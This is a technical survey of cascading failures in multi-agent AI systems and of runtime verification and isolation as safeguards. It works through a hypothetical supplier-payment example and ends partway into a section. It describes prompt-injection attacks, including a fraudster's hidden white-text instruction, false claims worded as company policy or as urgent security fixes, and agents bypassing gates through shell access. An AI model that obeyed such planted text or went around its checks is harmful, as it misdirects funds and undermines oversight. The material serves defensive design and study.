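# Runtime verification and architectural isolation against cascading failures in AI agent systems

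## Agent systems, cascading failures and the two safeguards

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and makes tool calls in a loop to carry out a task. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, such as sending an email, querying a database or making a payment. The model uses the result of each call to choose the next one, so a wrong step early in a task can lead to more wrong steps later. When several agents work together, the error can also pass from one agent to the next and into other systems, such as a bank or a customer's records. A cascading failure is a local error that spreads in this way, causing further errors in other steps, agents or systems.

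Two kinds of safeguard against cascading failures do not depend on the model behaving well. Runtime verification checks a run in progress against an explicit specification. Architectural isolation uses mechanisms outside the model to divide the system into parts and limit what each part can read, change or trigger in the others. Both ideas originated outside AI. Isolation dates back to work on the security of shared computers in the early 1970s, and runtime verification developed around 2000 as a lightweight method related to formal proofs about programs.

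### How agents work and how they connect

The language model inside an agent produces only text, and ordinary software around it runs the tools. The software sends the model the task, a description of each available tool and everything that has happened so far. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call, such as a call to the function "pay" with an account number and an amount. If it writes a tool call, the software runs the function, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run.

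Many agents also have memory. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for a session, from long-term memory, which persists across sessions. A false statement in long-term memory can therefore affect tasks in later sessions.

The model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which is which. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. They place text in data that the agent reads, and the model treats it as an instruction.

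A system of several agents adds connections between such loops. Agents send each other messages, and they may share memory, so that one agent reads what another wrote last week. They may also share tools, and two agents with access to the same database affect each other even if they never exchange messages. In their survey of the field, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that agents can forward, summarise and amplify a message, and can store it in shared memory, which is how a local failure becomes a failure of the system. OWASP's guide gives an example involving shared memory, in which an attacker plants a false refund policy in the memory of a customer-service system and every agent that consults the policy then grants the wrong refunds.

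### An invoice system, and one wrong account number

A hypothetical company pays its suppliers through four agents. Two data stores connect them: the company's ledger and a supplier file, which holds each supplier's bank details.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | Incoming emails and attachments | Extract supplier, amount, due date and account number |
| Planning agent | The extracted data, the supplier file, the ledger | Decide what to pay and when; edit the supplier file |
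| Payments agent | The planning agent's instructions, the supplier file | Send money through the bank |
| Reporting agent | The bank's confirmations | Update the ledger |

An agent system with no safeguards receives an invoice for €18,400 from Marlow Print, a supplier whose account number ends in 2291. The invoice comes in a forwarded email thread, which also quotes an old message with the bank details of a different company, whose account number ends in 7740. The reading agent picks up the number ending in 7740 instead of Marlow Print's.

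The reading agent passes on a record: Marlow Print, €18,400, due 30 June, account ending 7740. The record has no provenance, or note of where each value came from, so the later agents can't tell that the account number appeared in a quoted message. The planning agent finds an account ending 2291 in the supplier file, assumes that Marlow has changed banks, as suppliers sometimes do, overwrites the file with 7740 and orders the payment. The payments agent compares the order with the supplier file. They match because the planning agent wrote both, so the payment goes through. The bank confirms the transfer, and the reporting agent marks the invoice as settled.

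In July Marlow sends two more invoices, for €9,250 and €12,100, with the note "bank details as on file". The reading agent reads both correctly, but the planning agent takes 7740 from the supplier file and both payments go to the wrong account. When Marlow asks about the June invoice, the planning agent finds it settled in the ledger and closes the query. By now €39,750 has gone to the wrong company, and an accountant who compares the ledger with the bank statement will find no discrepancy.

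### The first fault and its spread

The first fault here is one misread number, and everything after it is spread. The planning agent's guess about a new bank was also a mistake, but it would not have made that guess without the misreading. The payments and reporting agents did their jobs correctly on the data they had. The distinction matters in practice because repairing the first fault does not repair the rest. If somebody improves the reading agent in August, the supplier file will still hold 7740, the ledger will still show three settled invoices and the money will still be gone.

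OWASP's December 2025 list of ten leading risks for agent applications includes cascading failures as entry ASI08. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarize the entry in the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, as "False signals cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact". SC Media, a security trade outlet, paraphrases it as the amplification of an initial defect into system-wide impact, with symptoms such as rapid propagation and spread between tenants (separate customers of one service). On that reading, the entry covers how a fault spreads, while other entries, such as poisoned memory or misused tools, cover many of the initial faults.

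The launch post describes the ten risks as lived experience and gives a real case for six of them. Its case for goal hijacking is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data. It gives no case for cascading failures. This is only weak evidence that large cascades were rare in deployed systems at the end of 2025, because cascades are also hard to recognise afterwards, as investigators tend to classify an incident by whatever started it.

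A second OWASP document, version 0.8 of its scoring system for agent risks (AIVSS), defines a cascading failure more narrowly, as the effect of a security compromise in one agent on other systems. Read strictly, this would exclude Marlow's invoice, where nobody attacked anything. Yet the document lists among the main risks the propagation of hallucinations (false statements that a model generates), whether accidental or induced by an adversary. It also lists "harmful collaboration", in which many agents each follow safe and valid instructions but the combined result does damage. This last case has no initial fault, so it falls outside the definition of cascading failure used here and is difficult for any safeguard that looks for the step that went wrong.

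### Honest errors and planted faults

In a variant of this example, the email contains no old thread and comes from a fraudster posing as Marlow. The fraudster announces a new account ending in 7740 and adds an instruction, in white text, for any automated reader to update the supplier file. From the planning agent onwards, the run may look exactly as before.

Some safeguards work the same way in both cases. A rule that the system may pay only accounts that a member of staff has confirmed by telephone stops both payments, because it applies to the action whatever caused it. Other safeguards work far better in one case than in the other. European account numbers contain two check digits that catch nearly every mistyped or swapped digit, but they don't stop a fraudster, who supplies a real account with correct check digits. They would not have caught the quoted account either, which was also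 real. Running the reading agent twice and comparing the answers helps when its mistakes vary from run to run, but it helps less against a planted instruction, which is there on every run. Keeping instructions in emails away from the agents that act defends against the white text. It does much less about a misreading, since a reading agent that cannot act can still pass on a wrong number.

Attacks differ from honest errors because an attacker can look for whatever the safeguard misses. A check that catches 99 of 100 honest errors cuts the losses from them by about 99%, if the errors each do about the same amount of damage. The same check gives little protection against an attacker who can try many emails and keep the one that works.

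Both kinds of fault can occur in the same cascade. In a scenario from OWASP's AIVSS, a compromised customer-service agent introduces corrupted data, and downstream agents for loans and fraud detection fail to validate it. They treat the resulting failures as temporary errors and keep retrying until they overwhelm the core systems and fraudulent transactions get through. The corrupted data comes from an attacker, while the retry loop is an unintentional design flaw. The scenario is hypothetical, but its mechanism requires nothing unusual.

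### Runtime verification

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart, 2009) gives the standard definition of runtime verification as techniques that check whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. The paper contrasts it with model checking and testing. Model checking examines every run that a mathematical model of the system allows. Testing executes the real system on chosen inputs, usually before release, and compares the output with the expected output. Runtime verification also observes the real system, but it checks one run at a time, on whatever input the system receives.

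*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, represents an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) and a rule as a formula φ, where π ⊨ φ means that the plan satisfies the rule. Model checking establishes whether π ⊨ φ holds for every plan π that the modelled agent could produce. A runtime check uses only the actions taken so far, a₁ to aₖ, to establish whether they already violate φ.

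For language models, checking the actual run is often the only practical form of verification. Nobody has a faithful model of which text a large language model will write next, and the number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length. Koohestani (2025), who presents the agent-monitoring prototype *AgentGuard*, states that checking the actual trace avoids this explosion but proves nothing about paths the system did not take. A proof made before release may also no longer hold once the agent operates in the real world. Testing can miss cases too. For example, a company could test its invoice system on 500 old invoices, none of which contained a forwarded thread with two sets of bank details. A runtime check would examine how the system handles such an email when it arrives.

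The monitor reads the trace and checks whether the run breaks a rule. A monitor that only writes to a log would have reported the payment to 7740 after the bank had sent it. A gate is a monitor that allows or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect, which makes it more useful for payments. A gate can fail by refusing a compliant action, such as a payment to Marlow's correct account (a false block), or by letting a violating action through (a miss).

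Some rules, such as "do not send anything embarrassing to a supplier", are too vague to check with ordinary code. For these, builders sometimes use a judge, a model that estimates whether an action breaks the rule. A judge can be wrong, and an attacker may have written the text it reads.

Gates are best suited to safety properties, which are rules whose every violation becomes visible at some finite point in the run and can't be repaired afterwards. "No payment goes to an unconfirmed account" is a safety property, because a violation is visible as soon as the payment happens. "The company eventually pays every valid invoice" is not, because at any given moment the payment may still come. Someone must also be able to write the rule beforehand, in a rule language that the monitor can evaluate. This is fairly easy for paying invoices but much harder for an open-ended task such as "sort out our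 relations with our suppliers", where nobody can list the steps, tools or success conditions before the agent starts.

### Isolation, least privilege and the reference monitor

Jing and colleagues use "isolation" to mean the separation of user inputs, tool access, execution channels, communication between agents, and material from the environment. They draw five corresponding boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, agent and agent, and the whole system and its environment. The wrong account number crossed several of these boundaries as it came in from the environment, passed between agents as a record, and became an action at the bank. The survey sorts each failure by the boundary where isolation first broke and traces its path from there.

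Its main contention is that systems are safer when their structure, rather than a prompt, enforces such boundaries. This conclusion is drawn from many design proposals, not from an experiment. For example, the model will usually follow an instruction in the planning agent's prompt such as "never change bank details without confirmation", but that instruction is just more text in the same stream as the email. A database that rejects the planning agent's writes to the supplier file blocks the change regardless of what the model has read.

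*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its primary purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors. In the invoice system, the reading agent would be able to open the mailbox and do nothing else, the payments agent would not be able to see emails, and any code the agents write would run in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no route to the bank. The planning agent would also lose its right to edit the supplier file. With that restriction, 2291 would have stayed in the file, and the payments agent would have found a mismatch when it made its comparison. However, a person would have to enter every genuine change of bank.

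Even when each tool is restricted, an agent can chain permitted tools in unexpected ways, as OWASP's guide describes. For example, it can fetch confidential data through one tool and place it in a reply that outsiders can read. Isolating parts of the system therefore still requires control over what passes through the connections left open.

James Anderson had described such a control three years before Saltzer and Schroeder, in his *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force. His reference monitor stands between a computer's programs and its files and devices, and it permits or refuses each access. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this: the system must always invoke it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

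A gate on an agent's tool calls is a reference monitor, so it must meet three demanding requirements: it must always be invoked, resist tampering and be small enough to examine in full. If the payments agent can also run shell commands on a machine that stores the bank password, it can bypass the gate. Tampering can be indirect, since a gate that checks payments against the supplier file is only as trustworthy as those allowed to edit that file. Forty lines of code that compare an account number with a list of confirmed accounts are easy to examine in full, but a judge model with billions of parameters is not, so it cannot meet the third requirement however well it scores in tests. The requirements also show why the two safeguards belong together. Isolation keeps the agent from going around the gate, and the gate checks for harmful requests that arrive by a permitted route, which isolation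 does not address.

### Three test sets

Researchers test these safeguards on shared benchmarks. AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, contains 97 realistic tasks in four settings (office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking) and 629 security cases, in which a prompt injection hidden in the data is meant to divert the agent from its task. STAC (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining), by Jing-Jing Li and colleagues in 2025, contains 483 cases in which the user leads an agent through a series of tool calls that look harmless individually but cause damage together.

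Tau-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024, tests customer service agents without an attacker. The agent serves a simulated shop or airline customer under a written company policy, and the benchmark compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state that correct handling would have produced.

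## Tracing how an error spreads between agents and limiting it

To contain an error, a builder first needs to know which agents it can reach. A dependency graph shows this by drawing each agent as a point, with an arrow from one agent to another if the second reads what the first writes. The builder can then use the graph to estimate how fast a false claim would spread and to compare ways of slowing it.

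### Drawing the graph

Logs are a better source for a graph's arrows than design documents, because agents often read more than the design suggests. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build their graphs from records of which messages entered which agent's context. Among the software frameworks they studied, MetaGPT passes a software project through fixed stages, but the reviewer at the end reads the requirements and the design as well as the code. In AutoGen's group chat, which they also studied, the agents speak one at a time, but every message joins a history that all of them read, so each agent has an arrow to every other.

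Shared memory and shared tools need their own points, since an error can remain there between tasks. In the invoice system, the main path runs from the reading agent through the planning agent, the payments agent, the bank and the reporting agent to the ledger. The planning agent also reads the ledger and writes to the supplier file, which it and the payments agent both read.

This drawing contains two loops. In the shorter one, the planning agent writes to the supplier file and later reads its own entry back, which is how the account ending in 7740 remained in use from June to July. The longer loop runs through the payment, the bank's confirmation and the ledger, then back to the planning agent. The agent closed Marlow's query because it relied on a ledger entry that resulted from its own order. The drawing also shows that the payments agent's check was worthless, because both inputs to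 the check trace back to the planning agent.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, recommends a similar exercise. The analyst breaks a plausible workflow into tasks, notes which agent depends on which, and marks every function that only one agent can perform. In the guide's example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a bar chart as "105K units". One agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, another reorganises the factory and a third books a fleet of trucks. The guide proposes planting this misreading in a sandboxed copy of the system and adding up the resulting costs. This test is worthwhile because a graph of the dependencies shows where an error can spread but not how likely it is to do so.

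### A model of the spread

The model that Xie and colleagues propose for that likelihood resembles models of epidemics. It follows a single false claim, such as "Marlow's account ends in 7740", through rounds of messages. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it does not count. The model has five ingredients:

- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t.
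- β (beta) is the copying probability, the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to one given reader in one round.
- δ (delta) is the recovery rate, the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.
- A is the graph as a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row i, column j if agent i reads agent j.
- ρ(A) is the spectral radius of that table, its largest eigenvalue in absolute size. If every agent reads exactly k others, ρ(A) is k.

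From one round to the next, the probability changes as follows:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, and the second covers agents that do not hold it yet. The product runs over every agent j that agent i reads and gives the probability that none of them passes the claim on, so one minus the product is the probability that at least one does. The formula simplifies by treating these attempts as independent. Two agents repeating the same claim in the same words may well be more or less persuasive than the formula implies.

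While few agents hold the claim, all the probabilities are small and the product is close to 1 − β · Σⱼ sⱼ(t). The update then reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix, (1 − δ)I + βA, where I is the identity matrix. The dominant growth factor of that matrix is 1 − δ + β · ρ(A) per round. It exceeds 1, and the claim spreads, when

β · ρ(A) > δ.

In a group of four agents that all read each other, ρ(A) = 3. For decentralised groups like this, Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025. The growth factor is 1 − 0.025 + 3 × 0.37 = 2.085, so the expected number of agents holding the claim roughly doubles at first. With one agent infected at the start, the full equation gives an average coverage of 52% after one round, 76% after two and 89% after three. If nothing else changed, β would have to fall below 0.025 / 3, or about 0.008, to stop the early growth, so a safeguard would have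 to prevent about 98% of the copying.

These values come from a rather artificial experiment in which five agents passed around a random, meaningless codeword, with 20 trials for each graph shape. An agent counted as infected only if it reproduced the codeword exactly, so the experiment measures how readily agents repeat a string, not how readily they believe false bank account details. Fits to the logs of realistic attacks gave similar values of β, between 0.27 and 0.36, for the two frameworks where every agent reads all the others, although the curves matched the data less well. The paper describes the criterion as a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

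### Cutting links or checking claims

The inequality implies that a cascade can be slowed by removing arrows (lower ρ), making agents slower to copy errors (lower β) or making them recover faster (higher δ). The table uses the fitted values β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for four agents in different arrangements.

| Arrangement of four agents | ρ(A) | Growth factor per round | Recovery rate needed to stop growth |
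|---|---|---|---|
| All read each other | 3 | 2.09 | Above 1.11 (impossible) |
| Hub exchanging messages with three others | 1.73 | 1.62 | Above 0.64 |
| One-way ring | 1 | 1.35 | Above 0.37 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.98 | Any above 0 |

In the fully connected group, recovery alone cannot stop the error from spreading, because that would require a recovery probability δ above 1. Even an agent that drops all false claims after each round will soon read them again from three other agents. Cutting links lowers the recovery probability needed, and in the ring, a check that clears 40% of infected agents each round would be enough.

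The table, however, overstates the benefit of cutting links because it holds β fixed. Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.67 for a hub with four other agents and 0.92 for a chain, both far above the 0.37 for the fully connected group. For five agents, β · ρ(A) is 1.48 when all read each other and 1.34 with a hub, so going from twenty arrows to eight barely changed the fitted speed of early growth. One possible reason is that an agent with a single source relies on it more heavily, but the fit may also be shifting some of the effect of the graph into β. In either case, halving the links may not halve the spread.

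Checking a message before delivery lowers β, while correcting a claim after an agent has adopted it raises δ. Correction is usually harder because other outputs already depend on the claim by then. In an experiment in the same paper, there were 1.0 rounds of contaminated output before an intervention at step 2, 2.9 before one at step 4, and 3.9 before one at step 6. Some increase is almost inevitable when intervention comes later, and these results don't show how much harder each later correction was.

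### Why a chain defeats the criterion

In a one-way chain, no path returns to its starting point, so no agent can reinfect an earlier one and the spectral radius ρ(A) is 0. This makes β · ρ(A) equal to 0 however readily agents copy, so the criterion predicts no sustained growth. Yet in the paper's layered arrangement, a chain of five agents, the codeword reached 92% average coverage.

Both results are correct, because the criterion describes the long run. With a δ of 0.005, an infected chain that receives no new errors recovers at half a percent per round, so halving the infection would take about 140 rounds, and the experiment lasted only five. Each link had a 92% chance of passing the codeword on in any round, so the codeword had a 72% chance of crossing all four links at the first attempt, and later rounds gave it more attempts.

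The criterion can therefore be used to identify risk in a system with loops, but not to show that a loop-free system is safe. This is a serious limit because many business workflows are pipelines, and an incorrect invoice needs to pass through the payments agent only once for the money to leave. Risk in a pipeline is better measured by multiplying the chances that an error survives each step on the way to the action that matters.

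### Predicting spread from the behaviour of single agents

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), which performs a more elaborate version of this multiplication and works on chains. REPA runs each task twice, once normally and once with an error planted in an input. A judge model then scores how far each agent's input and output differ between the two runs on four channels: factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.

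From these scores REPA estimates two matrices for each agent. One describes how errors in upstream outputs turn up in the agent's input, and the other how errors in the input turn up in its output. Multiplying them for every arrow gives a matrix W of one-step effects. W² then covers all two-step paths, W³ all three-step paths, and so on. The total effect comes from the sum

S = I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ,

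where L is the length of the longest path. The method treats each turn of a loop as a new set of points, so the sum always ends. A chain has no lasting growth for a spectral radius to detect, but its paths still contribute to S.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that require facts from several documents, using three Qwen models and six workflows, including a chain, a debate and a parallel vote. They compared the predicted and measured effects on the final output across test conditions. The rank correlation averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicts the effect on the final output directly from the planted error. REPA was hardly better than the regression at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It therefore seems much better suited to ranking designs by their exposure to errors than to estimating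 how large that exposure is. The scores also depend on a judge model. In a later audit, the chosen judge agreed fairly well with stronger models on factual errors (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on hallucinations (0.60). Yu and colleagues say the audit does not validate the older scores behind their main predictions.

The same approach can help locate a fault. In tests with one deliberately disabled agent, REPA identified that agent in 77% of cases, while looking for the largest local change succeeded in 43%. In a related test, restoring the original prompt of only the agent REPA selected raised accuracy from about 0.17 to 0.31, close to the undamaged system's 0.32. A live system would also need its shared files repaired.

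### Whether errors grow or shrink in practice

Experiments on real agent software have produced conflicting results about what usually happens to an error. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in six frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did. Several of the systems included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not reliably stop the spread.

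However, the notice had an advantage because the experimenters had placed it in the first agent's standing instructions, which a model is supposed to follow. When they sent a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it corrupted the final result in under 12% of runs in every setting but one (MetaGPT on mathematical problems, at 47%). When the claim included a phrase such as "per company policy" or was presented as an urgent security fix, it succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in about 32% to 52% in CrewAI. β therefore depends on the message as much as on the agents, and a value measured on clumsily worded honest errors will understate the danger from an attacker who writes persuasively.

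How far a falsehood spread also depended on where it was planted. In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, a falsehood planted at the coordinator reached every agent. One planted at an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors shrank as answers passed from one model to the next. Two or three models in sequence answered questions on ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and each model saw the earlier answers. In 250 chains of three models, the average hallucination score (from 0 to 1, where lower is better) fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. Between one model and the next, 35% of the tracked claims were corrected, 19% were weakened, 21% were preserved and 7% became worse.

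Some of that improvement probably comes from the order of the models. The paper's averages imply that GPT-5.3, which had the highest hallucination score, always went first in the main experiment, and that LLaMA-3-70B, which had the lowest, always went third. In a separate test that varied the order, chains ending with LLaMA-3-70B finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. Even the worst order did better than the single-agent baseline of about 0.42, so later agents seem to remove some errors, though fewer than the headline figure suggests.

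These experiments differ most in whether the next agent can detect the error. A model can detect a false statement about photosynthesis because its training covered the subject, but no model was trained on Marlow Print's account number. An agent can correct an error in a company's private data only by checking a source that the error has not reached, and in July the supplier file already contained the error.

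Yu and colleagues' results fit this reading. An error planted at one agent lowered final accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while an error in the input shared by all agents lowered it by 16 to 27 points. When the error was planted at one agent, the others still had correct information to work from.

Many failures don't begin with a false claim. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, published in 2025 by Mert Cemri and colleagues, introduced MAST, a taxonomy of failures that much of the later work builds on. According to a summary by Xie and colleagues, the analysis covered more than 1,600 traces and identified 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents and failures to verify the task. Weak delegation and ambiguous instructions were recurring causes. A model that follows one false claim from agent to agent misses cases in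 which an agent never asked for information it needed, because there is no message to trace.

### Screening messages on their way

To slow the spread, Xie and colleagues built a layer of software that sits between the agents and leaves the graph unchanged. It works on single claims rather than whole messages:

1. A small language model splits each outgoing message into separate factual claims.
2. A second model compares each claim with those the layer has already confirmed. It labels the claim green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them and yellow if it does neither.
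3. For yellow claims the operator chooses a policy. The cheapest mode forwards them with a warning, the balanced mode verifies only those from influential agents, and the strict mode verifies all of them against a knowledge base.
4. If a message contains a red claim, the layer holds the message back and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. After a fixed number of failed attempts it drops the claim and lets the rest through.

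In the invoice system, "Marlow's account ends in 7740" would contradict the confirmed record of 2291, so the layer would send it back. An account number for a new supplier would have no confirmed record to contradict, so the layer would mark it yellow. In the lowest-overhead mode, the layer would then pass it on with a warning that the payments agent might ignore.

The researchers compared the layer with three alternatives on three frameworks. In self-review, each agent checks its own message before sending it. AGrail, a guardrail, evaluates whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. A control-flow guard checks whether one agent is allowed to hand over to another.

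| Defence | Final result free of the planted error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Screening, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Screening, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Screening, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
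| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

According to the paper's abstract, the layer prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs across its modes. This is the average for the cheapest mode, and some settings did worse. On LangGraph, the cheapest mode stopped only 58% of the attacks that appealed to company policy, and none of the three modes stopped more than 77% of those that posed as security warnings. The gain is still very large, since almost every run without a defence ended in infection (98% in one set of tests).

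When the researchers removed the step that blocks messages and sends them back, only 3% of results stayed clean, even though the layer still labelled claims and used plenty of computing time doing so. Detecting false claims without blocking them therefore achieved almost nothing here. The choice of comparing model also mattered. On a hand-labelled set of claims, GPT-4o-mini had higher overall accuracy but passed 20.5% of the unsupported claims as supported, compared with 2.3% for a much smaller specialised model. The researchers used the smaller model because letting fewer unsupported claims through matters more for a first filter than overall accuracy.

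The layer slows cascades but doesn't make them impossible. In a test where all the agents read each other, it cut the fitted β from 0.26 to 0.05. With a spectral radius of 3 and a fitted recovery rate of 0, the growth factor was still 1.15 per round. By the end of the runs, the error had reached 17% of agents in the lightest mode and 8% in the strict mode, compared with 76% without the layer. A longer task would have given it more time to spread. The layer was also designed to speed up recovery, but the fitted recovery rate fell from 0.10 to 0 with the layer on, so all the measured benefit came from less copying.

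### Building boundaries between agents

Screening means checking every message to try to determine which claims are true, while isolation restricts what can pass between agents or which agents can receive it, regardless of whether it is true.

A **typed message** has fixed fields instead of free text. The reading agent might return a supplier identifier, an amount, a date and an account number, and ordinary code would reject anything else. This leaves little room for a planted instruction. It also prevents some misunderstandings. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it works but can't yet carry a full load. A second agent, which handles public announcements, takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal, and the surge causes a worse blackout. A field for the permitted load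 would have prevented this. But the code checks only the format of each value, so it would still accept the account number with 7740 in it, which was correctly formatted.

**Partitioned memory.** Giving each agent or task its own memory removes arrows from the graph, which eliminates many of the loops that carry errors into later sessions. Where agents must share a store, the builder can grant read and write access separately. In the invoice system, making the supplier file read-only for the planning agent removes the shorter loop but leaves the longer one, which runs through the ledger. Partitioning memory by customer or supplier also helps, because a false note about one supplier then can't affect how another is handled.

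IsolateGPT, a research design published by Yuhao Wu and colleagues in 2025, runs each application in an isolated environment with its own language model and memory, so no application reads another's conversation. A central hub passes requests between applications in a set format, and the user can approve or refuse an exchange. The hub is the weak spot, given how thoroughly a falsehood at the coordinator spread in the experiments with LangGraph and CrewAI. A hub made of ordinary code that forwards formatted requests is much less exposed than a language model that reads and summarises every application's messages.

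**Bulkheads** give each part of a system its own share of resources, such as connections, computing time or money, and prevent it from using another part's share. Michael Nygard popularised this software pattern in *Release It!* (2007); it is named after the walls that divide a ship's hull into watertight compartments. In OWASP's scenario of runaway retries, with separate connection pools, the loan agents could exhaust only their own pool, and fraud detection would keep running. A company could also run one copy of its invoice system per region, each with its own bank account and a limited balance. Bulkheads limit the damage from errors, including those nobody has foreseen, but do not correct them.

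**Circuit breakers.** Nygard's book also popularised the circuit breaker, a component that cuts a connection after too many failures. It usually has three states. While closed, it lets calls through and counts failures. When the count crosses a threshold, say five failures in a minute, the breaker opens and immediately refuses every call. After a waiting period it becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes; otherwise it reopens and the wait starts over.

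This works well for services that crash or time out, and it complements simple limits on retries and spending. Wrong content is harder to catch, because the call that sends €18,400 to the wrong account returns "success". A breaker for agents therefore needs other signals, such as the number of changes to bank details per week or mismatches between an order and an independently kept record. In the bar chart example, an order for ten times the usual volume of materials would be an obvious trigger.

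The reset rule also needs rethinking. Waiting may give a crashed server time to recover, but it won't correct a false entry in a supplier file. A trial payment to Marlow would go through without an error message, so the breaker would close and the losses would resume. When the breaker trips because of content, someone should have to find the source of the error and correct the shared stores before the connection reopens. The last step of the screening layer is also a small circuit breaker. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, it drops the false claim and forwards the rest of the message, so that two agents don't dispute the claim indefinitely.

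### Voting and shared mistakes

Another common idea is to have several agents do the same work and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents each misread 10% of invoices. If their mistakes are independent, two or more will be wrong together on 2.8% of invoices. If all three misread the same invoices in the same way, the majority answer is wrong on 10%, so using three agents costs three times as much as using one and is no more accurate.

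Agents on the same model tend towards the second case. They share training data, so they share its misconceptions and gaps, and a layout that confuses one copy will probably confuse the others. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse and illustrate it with five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one model, that overlook the same new kind of fraud and report high confidence because they agree. Using different models helps, but perhaps less than one would hope, since developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. The guide cites work by Estornell and Liu (2024), in which debates between similar models settled on the majority view, so extra copies reinforced a shared misconception.

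Shared input can also make a vote fail. Three quite different models may all pick the quoted account number if they read the same confusing email thread. A second reader is more useful if it has different evidence, such as the bank details in Marlow's signed contract.

Errors can also spread through conformity. Language models tend to agree with what they read, so an agent that sees two votes for 7740 may drop its own correct answer. A simple remedy is to collect all the votes before showing any of them. When agents have to discuss a question, varying who speaks first reduces the influence of the first answer.

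Reid and colleagues suggest tests for both problems. To find shared blind spots, builders can give every agent the same unfamiliar cases, whose answers are known, and look for confident agreement on wrong answers. To measure conformity, they can show an agent invented answers attributed to its peers and count how often it abandons a correct position. Measures of text similarity can miss shared mistakes, because agents may express the same one in different words.

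### What agents lose when they share less

Each of these measures also stops true and useful messages. The clearest evidence is Xie and colleagues' comparison of defences, in which AGrail kept 79% of final results free of the planted error, but only 11% were both free of it and usable, because the system often failed to finish its task after losing whole messages. On AutoGen, against claims that appealed to company policy, the figures were 89% and 0%. The comparison may be unfair to AGrail, which the researchers adapted from another purpose, but it shows why a report on such a defence should always include the share of tasks that the agents completed. Every condition included an attack, so even the screening layer's better figures don't measure how often it would spoil a run with no attack.

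Correction by later agents has a similar drawback. In the three-agent chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, the hallucination score improved, which can happen when an answer says less, but factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. About 11% of the tracked claims disappeared from one agent to the next, and agents damaged or removed another 4% that had been correct.

In the invoice system the losses would be easy to overlook. Marlow's July invoices carried the note "bank details as on file", which might have made an attentive reader suspicious because the supplier file had changed only weeks earlier. A form with four fields would have left that note out. Removing the planning agent's access to the ledger would have kept it from closing Marlow's query because of a false entry, but also from answering ordinary questions about late payments. Before cutting a link, a builder can estimate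 such losses by replaying old tasks without it and counting how many the agents still complete correctly.

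## Keeping untrusted data away from the component that acts

Cutting links between agents does not stop an error from spreading within a single agent. If the same model reads emails and can send money, a false statement in an email can lead directly to a wrong payment. The model handles the email and the payment in a single stream of text, and *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of hosted language models, found no point at which current models enforce a boundary within that stream.

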